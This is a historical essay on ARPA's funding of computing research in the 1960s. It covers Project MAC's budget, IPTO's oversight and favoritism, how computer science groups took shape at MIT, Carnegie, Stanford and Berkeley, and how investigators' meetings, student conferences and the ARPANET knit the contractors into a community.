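MAC's first contract was for $2,220,000, according to MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964), and ONR awarded it on ARPA's behalf. Licklider recalled that the SDC contract left him $5 million or $7 million for everything else. MAC's first award was therefore 32 to 44 percent of what he could allocate in a year.

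MAC received about $25 million from 1963 to 1970, an average of $3.1 million a year if that covers eight years of funding. IPTO's whole budget in 1965 was $15 million, so an average year of MAC's funding would have been about 21 percent of it.

The true share in 1965 was probably somewhat lower, because the project's funding grew later. C2 Wiki's *Mit Project Mac*, which cites the economist Kenneth Flamm, puts the initial funding at a little over $2 million a year and the peak at $4.3 million in 1969. The share would have been 15 percent at the level of the first contract, which is still a large share for one university.

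MIT then divided the money. *A Marriage of Convenience*, a history of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory by Chiou, Music and colleagues, found that the artificial intelligence group got roughly a third of Project MAC's ARPA funds, or about $1 million in an average year. At NSF, the group would have had to win that money one proposal at a time, and little was available. In 1967 NSF's new computing office had $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to institutional support, mainly campus computing services. That left $1.5 million for everything else the office did nationwide, about half of what MAC got in an average year.

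### What "trust" meant in practice

Licklider said that his boss, Jack Ruina, took the time to understand the plan and then wanted only a periodic report on whether it was on track. He later told Ruina that he regarded this as a kind of "benign neglect".

But the IPTO directors checked a good deal, and could do so because they knew the subject. Norberg, later the office's historian, attributed much of its success to recruiting technically able people from the research community and giving them unusual freedom. These managers could visit a laboratory and tell whether a system was any good. They also heard proposals from everywhere, so they knew what competing laboratories were doing.

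Licklider allowed for failure even by researchers he knew. Groups at MIT and the RAND Corporation were using different electrical methods to build tablets for drawing on a computer. He thought he should fund both projects, because "people tend to goof up on these". This meant paying twice for the same device, but he did not have to rely on either group.

Milestones probably did less to control the research. Licklider advised researchers not to ask why they had to have milestones, which suggests that he wanted them for readers elsewhere in the Pentagon and judged the work by other means.

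The power to withhold money mattered more, and officials did not always have to state the threat. When Roberts refused to leave MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for ARPA, Taylor asked Herzfeld to confirm that ARPA supplied 51 percent of the laboratory's funds. Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director and said it would be in everyone's interest for Roberts to take the job. Roberts took it within weeks, and Taylor liked to say that he had "blackmailed him into fame".

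It is less clear how often directors ended a large project because the work was bad. Roberts was sure he had terminated programs, but he could not think of a large one when Norberg asked. He remembered closing the RAND project after its people had left, and doing less with SRI once its program had stopped working well. He said a project had usually run down or lost its leader before it ended. The office may have seldom needed to cut anyone off because it chose well, or it may have been reluctant to cut off people it knew.

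The friendships that helped the office act quickly also made favoritism easy. Soon after Ivan Sutherland became director, he went back to Lincoln Laboratory, where he had worked alongside Roberts, and asked whether Roberts needed funding. Licklider had inherited a contract with SDC, and he suspected that someone from the company had arranged it during a year in the Secretary of Defense's office.

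A formal competition did not necessarily prevent this. The office invited bids for the ARPANET, and an evaluation group ranked another company first and BBN second, but Taylor overruled the group. He argued that BBN's people came from the same research culture as the university laboratories where they would have to work, and that many of them already knew one another. This reason was sensible, and BBN built a network that worked, but an official who merely wanted to help his friends could have given the same reason.

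Mistakes could also go unexamined. An official in the Secretary's office wanted Licklider's money for something else and got a younger man to write a letter saying the research had no real value. The younger man knew Licklider and told him about it, and the two agreed to forget the letter. The criticism may have been worthless, and Licklider believed it came from a bureaucratic rival, but nobody independent ever considered it.

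Roberts described a more expensive case, the ILLIAC IV, a very fast computer the University of Illinois designed with ARPA's money. The university chose a new type of circuit that was not ready, and Roberts said he was not involved closely enough at the time to prevent that choice. He thought the other principal investigators would have preferred to end the project and use the money themselves. He kept it going because he believed that a big, visible machine brought in more money from Congress than it cost.

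Defenders of the system reply that peer review would have led to worse mistakes. Roberts gives the example of the ARPANET, which he says the principal investigators would have turned down if he had asked them to vote. This is good evidence against letting grantees decide, but weaker evidence against peer review. By his account, the investigators thought a network was probably a good idea for some later date, but objected to giving up time on their own computers. Outside reviewers would not have had that reason to object.

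Taylor also argued in ARPA's defense that researchers seeking support for individual work could find it elsewhere. If ARPA wrongly turned someone down, NSF or ONR might still fund them. This argument works for a theorist who needs a salary and a student or two, but less well for a group that needs its own computer, because, as Kita notes, no other federal agency had as large a budget for computer research.

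Taylor took the danger of favoritism seriously. "Power corrupts," he told McJones, and he thought that nobody should stay long in a job with so much money and leverage. He left once he knew that the ARPANET would work. Short terms meant that a researcher whom one director disliked could try again with the next. They helped less when the whole circle overlooked someone, because the next director usually came from it.

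## What did the money build at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and Berkeley?

ARPA's contracts at these four universities paid for research groups and their computers. The universities controlled their own departments, which appoint professors, admit students and award degrees, and each incorporated computer science in its own way.

| University | What ARPA mainly paid for | Where the university put computer science |
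|---|---|---|
| MIT | Project MAC | In electrical engineering |
| Carnegie | Computer science in general | In its own department, from 1965 |
| Stanford | Artificial intelligence | In mathematics from 1961, then in its own department from 1965 |
| Berkeley | A medium-sized time-sharing system | In two places at first, then with electrical engineering from 1973 |

### MIT

MIT had an interactive computer and an early time-sharing system before ARPA's money arrived. The Research Laboratory of Electronics had the TX-0, an early transistor computer on loan from Lincoln Laboratory since 1958. A student could sit at its console, watch a program fail and fix it on the spot. IBM had donated a much more powerful mainframe to the Computation Center, on the condition that MIT used it for one eight-hour shift a day, some forty other New England colleges shared the second, and IBM had the third. Fernando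 Corbató, the center's assistant director, led the small group that built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) there. At the first demonstration, in November 1961, CTSS served four people and swapped their programs to and from magnetic tape.

MIT also had an artificial intelligence group. John McCarthy told Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with John McCarthy*, that he and Marvin Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, the electronics laboratory's director, in a hallway and asked him for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner replied, "How about six graduate students?" The laboratory had promised to support six mathematics students and had nothing for them to do. Chiou and colleagues heard a different version, in which the two men asked for and got $50,000. McCarthy said Wiesner could be so generous because the laboratory had an open-ended contract with the armed services. Block funding had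 started artificial intelligence at MIT a few years before IPTO existed.

MIT lacked a senior person to bring these groups together. In MIT's *The Birth of Time-Shared Computing*, an introduction to a talk by Robert Fano describes MIT in the early 1960s as having all the ingredients of a computer science department but no focus or leadership, since most of the people involved were young. McCarthy had urged MIT to buy a large computer for time-sharing. The administration hoped for a cheap or free one from IBM and asked him to study the demand first. He thought this was like asking ditchdiggers whether they needed steam shovels, and he left for Stanford in 1962.

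Fano, a full professor, led the project. He and Licklider discussed it in November 1962 on a train from Hot Springs, Virginia, to Washington, and MIT submitted the proposal on January 1. The dean of engineering told his secretary to file it under "FF", for "Fano's Folly". McCarthy had heard that Licklider virtually forced the project on MIT, but Fano remembered a more equal arrangement.

Project MAC began in July 1963, and its members kept their positions in their own departments. The project had about 300 staff in its first year and 475 in its third, according to *History* by Tom Van Vleck, a former MAC programmer. About a third of its resources went to artificial intelligence, a third to building time-sharing systems, and a third to researchers in other subjects who wanted to use computers.

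MAC bought its own IBM mainframe with ARPA's money and had CTSS running on it by November 1963. The Computation Center also ran CTSS, but it had to keep providing batch service to the rest of the university. In 1966–67 about 350 people used more than 3,000 hours on MAC's machine. By then users had written about half of the system's commands, so Licklider's idea that people would build on one another's programs had worked, at least among people who shared a computer.

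MAC's second system, Multics, was meant to run day and night, like an electric utility. Its predecessor, CTSS, could not run continuously, and its aging computer had little room for more memory or processors. General Electric supplied the computer for Multics and Bell Telephone Laboratories joined the project in 1964, but the work took about twice as much time and money as planned. In 1968 ARPA appointed a review committee, which recommended continuing the project, though people had expected it to recommend cancellation. Bell Laboratories left in April 1969, and MIT opened Multics to its users that October.

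ARPA's spending on Multics is uncertain. One estimate is $2 million a year for eight years, or $16 million. That would be nearly two-thirds of the $25 million MAC received, but systems research got only a third of the resources, so the estimate may include money for other parts of the project. MIT got a working service, and Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer line, sold Multics commercially from 1973. It was a modest success, with more than 80 sites installing it. Its indirect influence was much larger, because some of the Bell researchers who had worked on it later wrote Unix, an ancestor of many of today's operating systems.

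The artificial intelligence group never really merged with the rest of MAC. Its programmers had learned on machines like the TX-0 that they had to themselves, and McCarthy recalled that some of them threatened to destroy the group's new PDP-6 computer if anyone put time-sharing on it. They eventually wrote their own time-sharing system and named it the Incompatible Timesharing System.

The group's funding is uncertain. Fano recalled in 2014 that it had a separate ARPA contract, and he suspected that somebody had not trusted him to give it enough money. Aspray, who was interviewing people for a history of the office, understood that MAC's block grant had covered both groups for several years.

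In 1970 the artificial intelligence group left Project MAC. Chiou and colleagues found no single cause and concluded that the split only formalized an existing separation. According to another account, Minsky wanted more floor space and could get it only as the head of a separate laboratory. Wiesner (1971), by then MIT's provost, wrote in his formal announcement of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that the group had grown to the point where separate management was natural. He listed ARPA, NASA and NSF as its funders.

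The rest of MAC became the Laboratory for Computer Science in 1975, and the two laboratories merged again in 2003. Licklider had succeeded Fano as MAC's director in 1968, and so managed money from a contract he had awarded while at ARPA.

MIT's computer scientists stayed in the electrical engineering department, which later added computer science to its name. Some accounts date a computer science department at MIT to 1968, but it cannot have been a separate one of any importance. Wiesner's notice of January 1971 lists Minsky as a professor of electrical engineering and gives electrical engineering and mathematics as the main sources of the laboratory's staff. By January 1971, Project MAC had given the computer scientists money, machines and offices for more than seven years, so they could do without a department of their own.

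### Carnegie

Artificial intelligence at Carnegie began with the study of organizations. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), Newell described how he had helped to build a mock air defense center at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Crews of 20 or 30 people worked there for up to a month, watching simulated radar screens for Soviet bombers. System designers had thought such a center could handle about 15 planes, but the crews learned to handle many times more.

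Newell produced the radar pictures on IBM card machines, so from the start he used computing for something other than arithmetic. In November 1954 he heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory describe a small program that recognized patterns. He realized that a computer could process symbols of any kind, and he compared the experience to a religious conversion. Soon afterward he moved to Pittsburgh to work with Herbert Simon, an organization theorist at Carnegie's business school. In 1956, several months before the campus had a computer, the two of them and Cliff Shaw of RAND wrote what Carnegie Mellon University calls the first artificial intelligence program.

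Alan Perlis ran the new Computation Center. According to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Carnegie Mellon Celebrates 50 Years of Computer Science Excellence*, the center brought together researchers from business, psychology, electrical engineering and mathematics. In 1958 Perlis began teaching freshmen programming, in what the university says was the country's first such course. An interdisciplinary doctorate in computer science followed in 1961. Carnegie therefore had a research program, a degree and three strong leaders before IPTO opened. Newell named the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Institute of Mental Health among the early funders of this kind of research.

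ARPA was funding Carnegie by 1963, and it came to treat the university as a center of excellence in computer science. McCarthy explained that ARPA gave him money at Stanford only for artificial intelligence, while at Carnegie it did not fund that work separately from the rest of computer science. Carnegie's researchers could therefore decide for themselves how to divide the money between programming languages and artificial intelligence.

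Carnegie's computer science department was founded with a private gift. In the summer of 1965, Physics Today's *New computer department* (1965) reported that Carnegie was setting up the department, at first for graduate students only, with $5 million from Richard K. Mellon. The plan was to spend $2 million on a building, $1 million on a computer, $750,000 on a permanent professorship and the remaining $1.25 million on five years of research. That came to $250,000 a year for research, slightly less than the $300,000 that Licklider thought a useful group needed, so the department would still have wanted another source of research money. But Mellon's gift endowed a professorship, which a research contract would not normally have done. In the late 1980s the department grew into a separate school of computer science.

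### Stanford

Stanford's department grew out of numerical analysis, and ARPA had little to do with its founding. George Forsythe came to Stanford as a professor of mathematics in 1957, and in 1961 he and John Herriot founded a Division of Computer Science inside the mathematics department. In 1964 the division still had only three regular faculty members, Forsythe, Herriot and McCarthy, according to a timeline reproduced by Jio Institute. The founders wanted to appoint people in programming languages and artificial intelligence, which were certainly not research mathematics, according to a MathWorks history of the department. They got their own department in January 1965.

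McCarthy set up his laboratory almost independently of the department. "I just sort of announced the artificial intelligence laboratory, appointed myself director," he told Aspray. The Digital Equipment Corporation more or less gave him a small PDP-1 computer. When he applied to ARPA, Licklider was reluctant and said the two of them had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider did not, but eventually gave him a small contract.

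The PDP-1 soon proved too small. McCarthy planned to write programs that reasoned by logic, and these needed a large memory. He also wanted to build robots. To pick up an object, a robot has to know how the object is laid out as well as what it is, so he thought robotics would force researchers to go beyond programs that sorted patterns into categories. In his first proposal, he predicted that a robot would assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years, which he later admitted was far too optimistic.

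After Sutherland replaced Licklider, McCarthy asked for a PDP-6, which by his estimate cost about as much as employing one person for 30 years. He said he set up a large project partly to get a large computer. Stanford housed the laboratory about five miles away, in a building that a telephone company had almost finished and then decided not to use. By about 1974 ARPA was budgeting $1.25 million a year for the laboratory's work.

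ARPA sometimes cut an item from a proposal, but McCarthy said it never criticized or tried to influence what he did with the money. He did not treat the money as general support for the department. When Donald Knuth and Robert Floyd, who both became famous for work on algorithms, joined the faculty, he paid for their first year. Forsythe had apparently hoped he would keep paying, but McCarthy said he could not. In 1980 McCarthy closed the laboratory as an organization because he no longer wanted to be responsible for raising money for other people. By then the heads of its research groups could raise their own.

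Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Newell and Simon, ran a smaller project alongside McCarthy's. He moved to Stanford from Berkeley in January 1965, and said in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989) that his ARPA funding moved with him "without losing a step". He and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed Dendral, a program that interpreted the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify molecules. Feigenbaum considered it the first expert system, a program that uses specialists' knowledge to solve problems in their field.

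ARPA let Feigenbaum depart from the work he had proposed. He could switch to machine learning halfway through a year if he decided it had become the most interesting problem. When Dendral began to succeed, Licklider, by then in his second term at IPTO, told him he should be asking for twice as much money. Feigenbaum doubled his request and later roughly doubled it again, which took it from about $200,000 a year to $800,000.

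Feigenbaum also remembered that Robert Taylor gave him a contract separate from McCarthy's in 1966 or 1967, but the separation seems to have been incomplete. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA to renew both men's projects, and *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973) lists both under one ARPA order. Taylor may have given Feigenbaum control of his own budget while leaving the two projects under the same order.

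Neither man depended entirely on ARPA. McCarthy and a colleague, Patrick Suppes, got a grant, which McCarthy thought came from NSF, to put time-sharing on the PDP-1 for computer-aided teaching. Feigenbaum said that over the years NIH had given him more money than ARPA had. But he much preferred dealing with ARPA, because NIH used peer review and each renewal took him about half a year.

### Berkeley

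Licklider went to Berkeley to start two projects. He asked Feigenbaum, then a young assistant professor, to work on artificial intelligence, and Harry Huskey, who was well known for his work on computers, to build a time-sharing system. Feigenbaum had never met Licklider and guessed that Newell and Simon had recommended him. Licklider already had MIT working on time-sharing with a large computer, and he wanted Berkeley to compete using a medium-sized one.

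The project, later known as Project Genie, kept losing its leaders. Huskey left for a year's sabbatical in India almost as soon as the money arrived, which Feigenbaum called "a kind of crushing blow". David Evans, who had just joined the faculty, took over. He and Feigenbaum chose the SDS 930, a computer from a young company called Scientific Data Systems. Feigenbaum then left for Stanford, and Evans later moved to Utah. Mel Pirtle and Wayne Lichtenberger directed the engineering, with students including Butler Lampson, Charles Thacker and Peter Deutsch.

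The Berkeley group had to modify the SDS 930, an ordinary commercial machine, so that many programs could share its memory safely. A simple computer gives each program one unbroken stretch of memory, so a program may have to wait if the free space is scattered in small pieces, even when there is enough in total. The group added paging, which divides memory into equal-sized blocks and gives each program a table of the blocks it may use.

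Suppose a program needs four blocks, and the free ones are numbers 3, 9, 10 and 22. When the program refers to its first block, the hardware looks in the table and goes to number 3; for the second, it goes to number 9, and so on. The program runs as if it had one continuous stretch of memory. It also cannot reach a block that is not in its table, so one user's mistake does not damage another user's work.

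Scientific Data Systems began selling the modified computer as the SDS 940 in 1966. The company installed Berkeley's changes by hand in ordinary 930s, and it could use the software freely because the government had paid for it. The Computer History Museum's *SDS 940 Computer* puts the price at about $125,000. For comparison, an IBM 709, the kind of mainframe on which MIT first demonstrated CTSS, cost $3 million when it came out in 1957.

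By one account, Berkeley's machine served forty or fifty people at a time, compared with about thirty on CTSS. Berkeley's users may have been doing lighter work, but the result still supports Licklider's decision to fund a second, cheaper design. Engelbart's group at SRI ran its system on a 940, and so did Tymshare, which the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing as a Business* describes as America's best-known seller of time-sharing services.

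Genie did not become a permanent laboratory, and several of its members left to start a company. Meanwhile, Berkeley was arguing about where computer science belonged. Lotfi Zadeh, who chaired electrical engineering from 1963 to 1968, played a key role in adding computer science to that department's name, according to Óbuda University's *Prof. Dr. Lotfi A. Zadeh*. A separate computer science department formed in the College of Letters and Science, and Berkeley merged the two in 1973. Academic politics settled the matter, as at Stanford, and ARPA's project seems to have played little part.

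### How the students were supported

Graduate students did much of the work in these groups, and most earned their living as research assistants. McCarthy hired students only for specific projects, but he let them write their theses on the same work and took a broad view of what was relevant. He thought that MIT and Carnegie had used ARPA's money more freely to support students in general. Van Vleck's counts from the project's progress reports add up to 195 MIT theses in the four years from 1964 to 1968, though he warns that the counts are imprecise.

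Figures on student support are better for a later period. The National Research Council found that about 56 percent of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had federal support between 1985 and 1995, and that research assistantships alone supported 46 percent. Nationally, the share of students in these fields with federal support rose from 14 percent in 1985 to 20 percent in 1996.

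At Stanford the share was 27 percent in 1997, but an estimated 50 to 60 percent among doctoral students. The overall figure was presumably lower because Stanford had many master's students, who more often pay for themselves.

These percentages show that the early centers still relied on federal money much more than other universities did. But they cover every federal agency and begin more than twenty years after Licklider's first contracts, so they don't establish how many students ARPA supported in the 1960s or whether those students would have had funding without it.

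### Leaders, freedom and machines

All four groups needed a computer they controlled, and this set a minimum size for the awards. NSF's campus computing centers did not meet that need. According to Feigenbaum, a typical NSF research grant of the time was $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and the most anyone could expect was about $75,000. That would pay for one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary. An SDS 940, which was cheap for a time-sharing computer, cost about as much as four typical grants.

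ARPA contributed to artificial intelligence largely by increasing the scale of research. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* credits Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon with founding the field's three leading laboratories. All four had started with funding from other sources. McCarthy recalled that the earlier projects at places like IBM and Lincoln Laboratory usually had two or three people and no computer of their own.

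The groups needed different kinds of leaders. Fano's project drew on people from across MIT, so it needed a senior professor other departments would listen to. McCarthy needed very little from Stanford beyond a building. Carnegie had three leaders who already worked together across several departments.

Berkeley's group had the least stable leadership and still built one of the most useful machines. A well-defined task and exceptionally good students probably helped. But no senior professor stayed to turn the project into a laboratory, whereas MAC survived several changes of director because MIT had made it part of the university.

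ARPA gave all four groups a good deal of freedom, though McCarthy's contract had narrower terms. His staff had to build a time-sharing system to do their work, but since nobody was paying them to study time-sharing, they did not have to publish what they learned. Some of their innovations were lost as a result, which McCarthy regretted.

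## How did ARPA turn separate contractors into a community?

In the 1960s, laboratories could seldom use one another's programs. Before Lawrence Roberts joined IPTO, he wrote operating systems, compilers and graphics programs for the TX-2, a computer that existed only at Lincoln Laboratory. "Everything I did was useless to the rest of the world," he told Norberg. Researchers elsewhere could only read about the work in papers, which came out slowly.

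Licklider recalled giving each laboratory some of the topics that interactive computing needed, without expecting the parts to fit together into one system. To make up for this, he planned to bring the contractors together often, so they could talk late into the night and "maybe drink a little alcohol".

### Meetings of the principal investigators

In an interview Pelkey recorded in 1988, Robert Taylor credited Licklider with starting the yearly meeting of principal investigators (Computer History Museum, *Interview of Robert William “Bob” Taylor*, 2010). Licklider planned an early meeting for Palo Alto in May 1963. Alan Kay's *The Early History Of Smalltalk* describes a later one in Alta, Utah, where about 20 contractors spent three days at a ski lodge. The meetings continued into the 1970s, and ARPA (1973) published the proceedings of a San Diego meeting held on January 8–10 of that year.

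Roberts said the investigators spoke in turn about what they were doing. There was usually no general topic, and nobody was assigned to sum up. Norberg had read the agendas for 1965 to 1971 and found them "very opaque", because they listed little more than discussion and an exchange of information. They don't show how sharply the investigators criticized one another. But each speaker faced both his rivals and the official who funded his work, which presumably encouraged him to have something to show.

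Roberts also tested his own plans on the investigators. For example, he thought that within about five years computers would be fast enough to make use of research on understanding speech. Before starting a program on it, he asked the investigators one by one whether they agreed, and refined the plan with their help.

Some meetings had a subject. Kay, then a graduate student at Utah, remembered another ski-lodge meeting, this one in Park City and about education. Marvin Minsky attacked traditional schooling there, and Kay first heard of the psychologist Jean Piaget and of Seymour Papert, who worked on how children could learn with computers. Kay later made computers for children his main interest.

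Licklider also brought together the officials who funded computing. For a time they met about once a month and told each other fairly openly what money they had. Taylor, then at NASA, told McJones that he met Licklider at the first meeting he attended. Licklider immediately began to discuss Taylor's master's thesis on hearing, and the two became close friends.

### Conferences for students only

At the Alta meeting, the Utah students sat in a ring around the contractors. Near the end, Taylor asked the students whether they had any comments. John Warnock, who later co-founded Adobe, said that ARPA's students did all the real work and would soon be the contractors' colleagues. He suggested that the students have their own yearly meeting, and Taylor arranged one for the next summer.

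Kay placed that meeting at Allerton House in Illinois in the summer of 1968. History of Computer Communications, an online history that grew out of Pelkey's interviews, dates the first student meeting to July 1968 at the University of Illinois, which owns Allerton House. When Pelkey suggested 1967, Taylor said only that it "could have been", so 1968 is more likely. Taylor kept the principal investigators away and sent Barry Wessler, the only person in his office under 30, who chaired the meeting.

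The students presented their own research. Kay had been designing a small personal computer, the FLEX machine, and he fitted the whole design onto a two-by-three-foot chart. His talk went well, but a tour of the university affected him most. There he saw his first flat-panel display, a one-inch square of glass and neon gas in which individual spots lit up on command. He spent the rest of the conference calculating when the FLEX machine's electronics would be small enough to fit on the back of such a screen, and arrived at the late 1970s or early 1980s. His account is stronger evidence for the value of the conferences than general praise, because he could trace a specific idea to the visit.

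Senior researchers also treated students as equals, at least in Kay's experience. In a recollection made available by Dynamicland (2014), a nonprofit computing laboratory, he said Roberts asked him to lead a committee on a supercomputer for artificial intelligence when he had only just finished his doctorate. The committee members, who included Minsky and the computer designer Gordon Bell, were "amazingly graceful" about it. In a memo from his own institute, VPRI (2004), Kay listed good will ahead of brilliant people when he tried to explain ARPA's success. Kay was one of the community's most successful students, though, and historians are less likely to have interviewed those who left the field.

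### A summer study, visits and new jobs

Licklider had liked summer studies since the early 1950s, when MIT ran one on undersea warfare. Physicists, mathematicians and anyone else who could contribute worked together intensively for two or three months. He then joined a similar study of air defense, which led to the creation of Lincoln Laboratory. So when he funded Project MAC in 1963, he asked MIT to hold a summer study on computing. In 1988 he explained what he had wanted from the study but not what it achieved, so how much it contributed to the community is uncertain.

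He had also wanted to send MIT's staff to help at other sites. Accounts from later in the decade mostly describe people visiting other laboratories or changing jobs. Douglas Engelbart came to Utah in early 1967 with his own film projector to show how his system worked, because audiences were not used to following a cursor. Kay adopted many of Engelbart's ideas for the FLEX machine. In 1968 he went to RAND and tried GRAIL, which recognized what a user drew and wrote on a tablet. It crashed often, but it convinced him that he had designed the FLEX machine's controls all wrong. The following year he moved to McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford.

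IPTO recruited from its own contractors. Robert Kahn was working on the ARPANET at BBN and could barely get along with his manager. Roberts heard about this and hired him, partly because he needed help with the network and partly because he did not want to lose Kahn. After Taylor left ARPA, he spent a year at Utah in a job that David Evans had created for him. He later recruited people to Xerox whose work he had funded at ARPA.

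### Shared software

Laboratories could exchange programs more easily if they had the same kind of computer. After Berkeley turned an SDS 930 into a time-sharing machine, Taylor asked the manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, to sell the new version, and offered it Berkeley's software and hardware changes free. Taylor is the only source for this story, and he plays the leading part in it. He said that the company's head, Max Palevsky, came to the Pentagon and told him the Berkeley group was playing in a sandbox, and that he told Palevsky to get out. A few minutes later one of Palevsky's staff, Rigdon Curry, returned and asked how he could help. Curry used the terminal in Taylor's office to demonstrate the system to customers and found 19 ready to buy it. The company then sold the machine as the SDS 940, and BBN bought several.

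Roberts hoped to do the same with Multics, which ARPA had paid MIT to develop, and he was angry that General Electric would not sell it to other laboratories and military groups. He turned instead to TENEX, an operating system that BBN had written with ARPA's money for the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10 computer. He persuaded Digital to take over support for TENEX, and he stopped funding new operating systems because he did not think another one was worth building. This made it easier for laboratories to share programs but ended ARPA's support for anyone who might have designed a better system.

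### Why Taylor and Roberts wanted a network

The ARPANET was the most expensive of these efforts, and Taylor's main reason for it was social. He had noticed that people who shared a time-sharing system became a community, because they came across each other's programs and data and learned what the others were interested in. He wanted the same thing to happen between sites. He also thought it was silly that he had a separate terminal in his office for each system and had to change seats to change computers.

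Taylor also gave more practical reasons when he asked ARPA's director for money in February 1966. The project would force researchers to find out how different kinds of computers could communicate. Experts on opposite coasts could work together, and sites could share specialized equipment. A network might also keep working when parts of it failed, which would interest the Defense Department. Taylor knew by then, or soon afterward, that the idea was feasible, because he had asked Lincoln Laboratory and SDC to send each other data over telephone lines, and the error rate was tolerable.

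Roberts wanted researchers to be able to use each other's work, and as IPTO's manager he also wanted to save money on computers. If one laboratory's machine was fully used and another's had spare capacity, a network would let ARPA send the first laboratory's jobs to the second instead of buying another machine.

### Getting the laboratories to join

That saving worried the laboratories. When Taylor visited contractors during 1966 to tell them about the plan, some immediately asked whether they would have to give up computing time to outsiders. Roberts said they wanted to "buy their own machines and hide in the corner", and named Minsky and McCarthy among them.

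Roberts used part of the 1967 investigators' meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to present the network and explain what he expected each investigator to do for it. He told them that it would be built and that they would be involved. His office also announced that it would not buy them new computers until they had used up the network's spare capacity. They depended on ARPA for their machines, so they had little choice but to take part.

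The meeting also led to a better design. Wesley Clark, the TX-2's designer, suggested putting a small computer at each site to handle the network's traffic. Each laboratory then had to connect its own machine only to that small computer. This partly answered the laboratories' objection, since their own computers would not have to spend time passing on other people's messages.

Accounts differ on the details. History of Information's *Wesley Clark Suggests the Use of Interface Message Processors on ARPANET* places Clark's suggestion at the meeting, in April. Taylor and Roberts remembered that he made it in a car afterward, and Taylor thought the meeting was earlier in the year. Taylor said Roberts had planned to control the whole network from one large computer in the middle of the country, while Roberts said he had planned to put the network software on every laboratory's own machine. Nobody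 disputes that the idea was Clark's, or that it came out of an investigators' meeting.

For the first four sites, Taylor looked for people who were willing to put staff on the project at once. Leonard Kleinrock at UCLA wanted to measure the network's traffic as research. Engelbart at SRI wanted to run an information service for its users, and Evans at Utah had programmers to spare. Taylor could not remember why UC Santa Barbara was the fourth, but agreed with Pelkey that it was probably included for convenience. MIT had plenty of programmers, but Taylor did not want to take them away from other work that mattered to ARPA.

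Much of the remaining design fell to students. From mid-1968, people ARPA had brought together from the first sites met to work out protocols, the rules by which their computers would exchange messages. According to History of Computer Communications, most of them were graduate students, and they were unsure how much authority they had. At the first meeting, nobody could answer the basic questions, and some wondered whether someone from the east would arrive to tell them what to do. They decided to meet again, and the meetings became the Network Working Group, which wrote the common standards that linked their laboratories.

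### What the laboratories did with it

Roberts recalled that within a couple of years of joining, the investigators were "raving" about how they could share research and write papers together. He thought the artificial intelligence laboratories gained most. His account is believable, but he gave no count of joint papers, and because he had forced the investigators to join, he had reason to remember that they came to like it.

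The network was not easy to use for such work at first. When Kahn organized a public demonstration in 1972, he needed about 50 people to help the sites connect their computers and prepare programs for visitors to try. They had to write interesting applications or adapt existing ones to the network, according to History of Computer Communications. Taylor also said the ARPANET never really addressed graphics, Utah's specialty.

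### A community or a closed circle?

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who belonged to the community and did well in it. They are good witnesses to who knew whom, who hired whom, and how they agreed on common rules, but their testimony cannot establish that the meetings and the network led to better research. The participating laboratories also had the most money and the best computers, and might have done equally good work if their leaders had never met.

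The same facts support a less flattering account, in which ARPA paid a small group of friends to meet, advise on one another's funding and hire one another's students. Taylor's choice of BBN over the evaluation group's favorite fits it. Kahn, quoted by the Good Science Project, called the firm "a kind of hybrid version of Harvard and MIT". When Pelkey asked in 1988 whether the competition had been close, Taylor said no and did not mention that he had overruled the group.

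The circle did let in ideas from outside. When Roberts presented his plan at a conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, he met Donald Davies' group from Britain, who were working on a similar network. They argued with him all night and persuaded him to consider telephone lines that carried 50,000 bits a second instead of 9,600, and he ended up using the faster lines. He was less receptive to staff of the Defense Communications Agency, who booed and hissed at his talks and told him the network could not work. They were wrong, but because the circle had its own meetings and generous funding, it could have ignored them just as easily if they had been right.

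Ideas entered the community more easily than people did. New contractors were uncommon, though Roberts funded the University of Hawaii's work on sending data by radio even though he knew nobody there. Students had an easier route. Kay had never heard of ARPA when he walked into Evans' office in 1966 looking for a job and a desk, and two years later he was presenting his own computer at Allerton House. But he got there because he happened to enroll at Utah. An equally good student in a department without an ARPA contract had no such conference to attend and, for most of the 1970s, usually no connection to the network.

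## Would computer science have formed without ARPA?

Three men who had given or received ARPA's money later described its effect on the field. Allen Newell made the strongest claim, telling Norberg in 1991 that "DARPA created computer science," though he also called this view part of the field's mythology. Telepolis quotes Lawrence Roberts as saying in April 1974, about half a year after he left the agency, that the country "never would have grown in the computer field the way it did" without ARPA. It also quotes an interview with Licklider, who was more cautious. He recalled that the people he funded had formed something of a community, and that a field had emerged from it.

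ARPA could have created a field that would not otherwise have existed, made computer science grow faster, changed what its researchers worked on, or decided who led it. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and the case is much stronger for some than for others.

### What Newell meant by computer science

Newell was talking about an institution whose members studied programming, artificial intelligence and the representation of knowledge as parts of one science. He thought almost nobody else had tried to build such a science. Mathematicians used computers for numerical analysis but did not make a science out of programming, engineers never imagined one, and people in industry had other aims.

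Norberg objected that ARPA's contractors were only the part of the computer science community that had ARPA's money. Newell replied that the contractors would have said they were the computer science community. He left out the people who built and used the fastest computers for atomic energy research, because physicists controlled that work. Excluding people who studied computing with different interests makes the claim true almost by definition.

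Roberts' experience as a student gives the claim some support. His doctoral thesis at MIT was about how a computer could perceive solid objects, but he had to ground it in psychology and mathematics because computing was not yet an accepted basis for a thesis. But he also guessed that 30 to 50 graduate students at MIT were already working with computers in 1960 or 1961, before IPTO opened.

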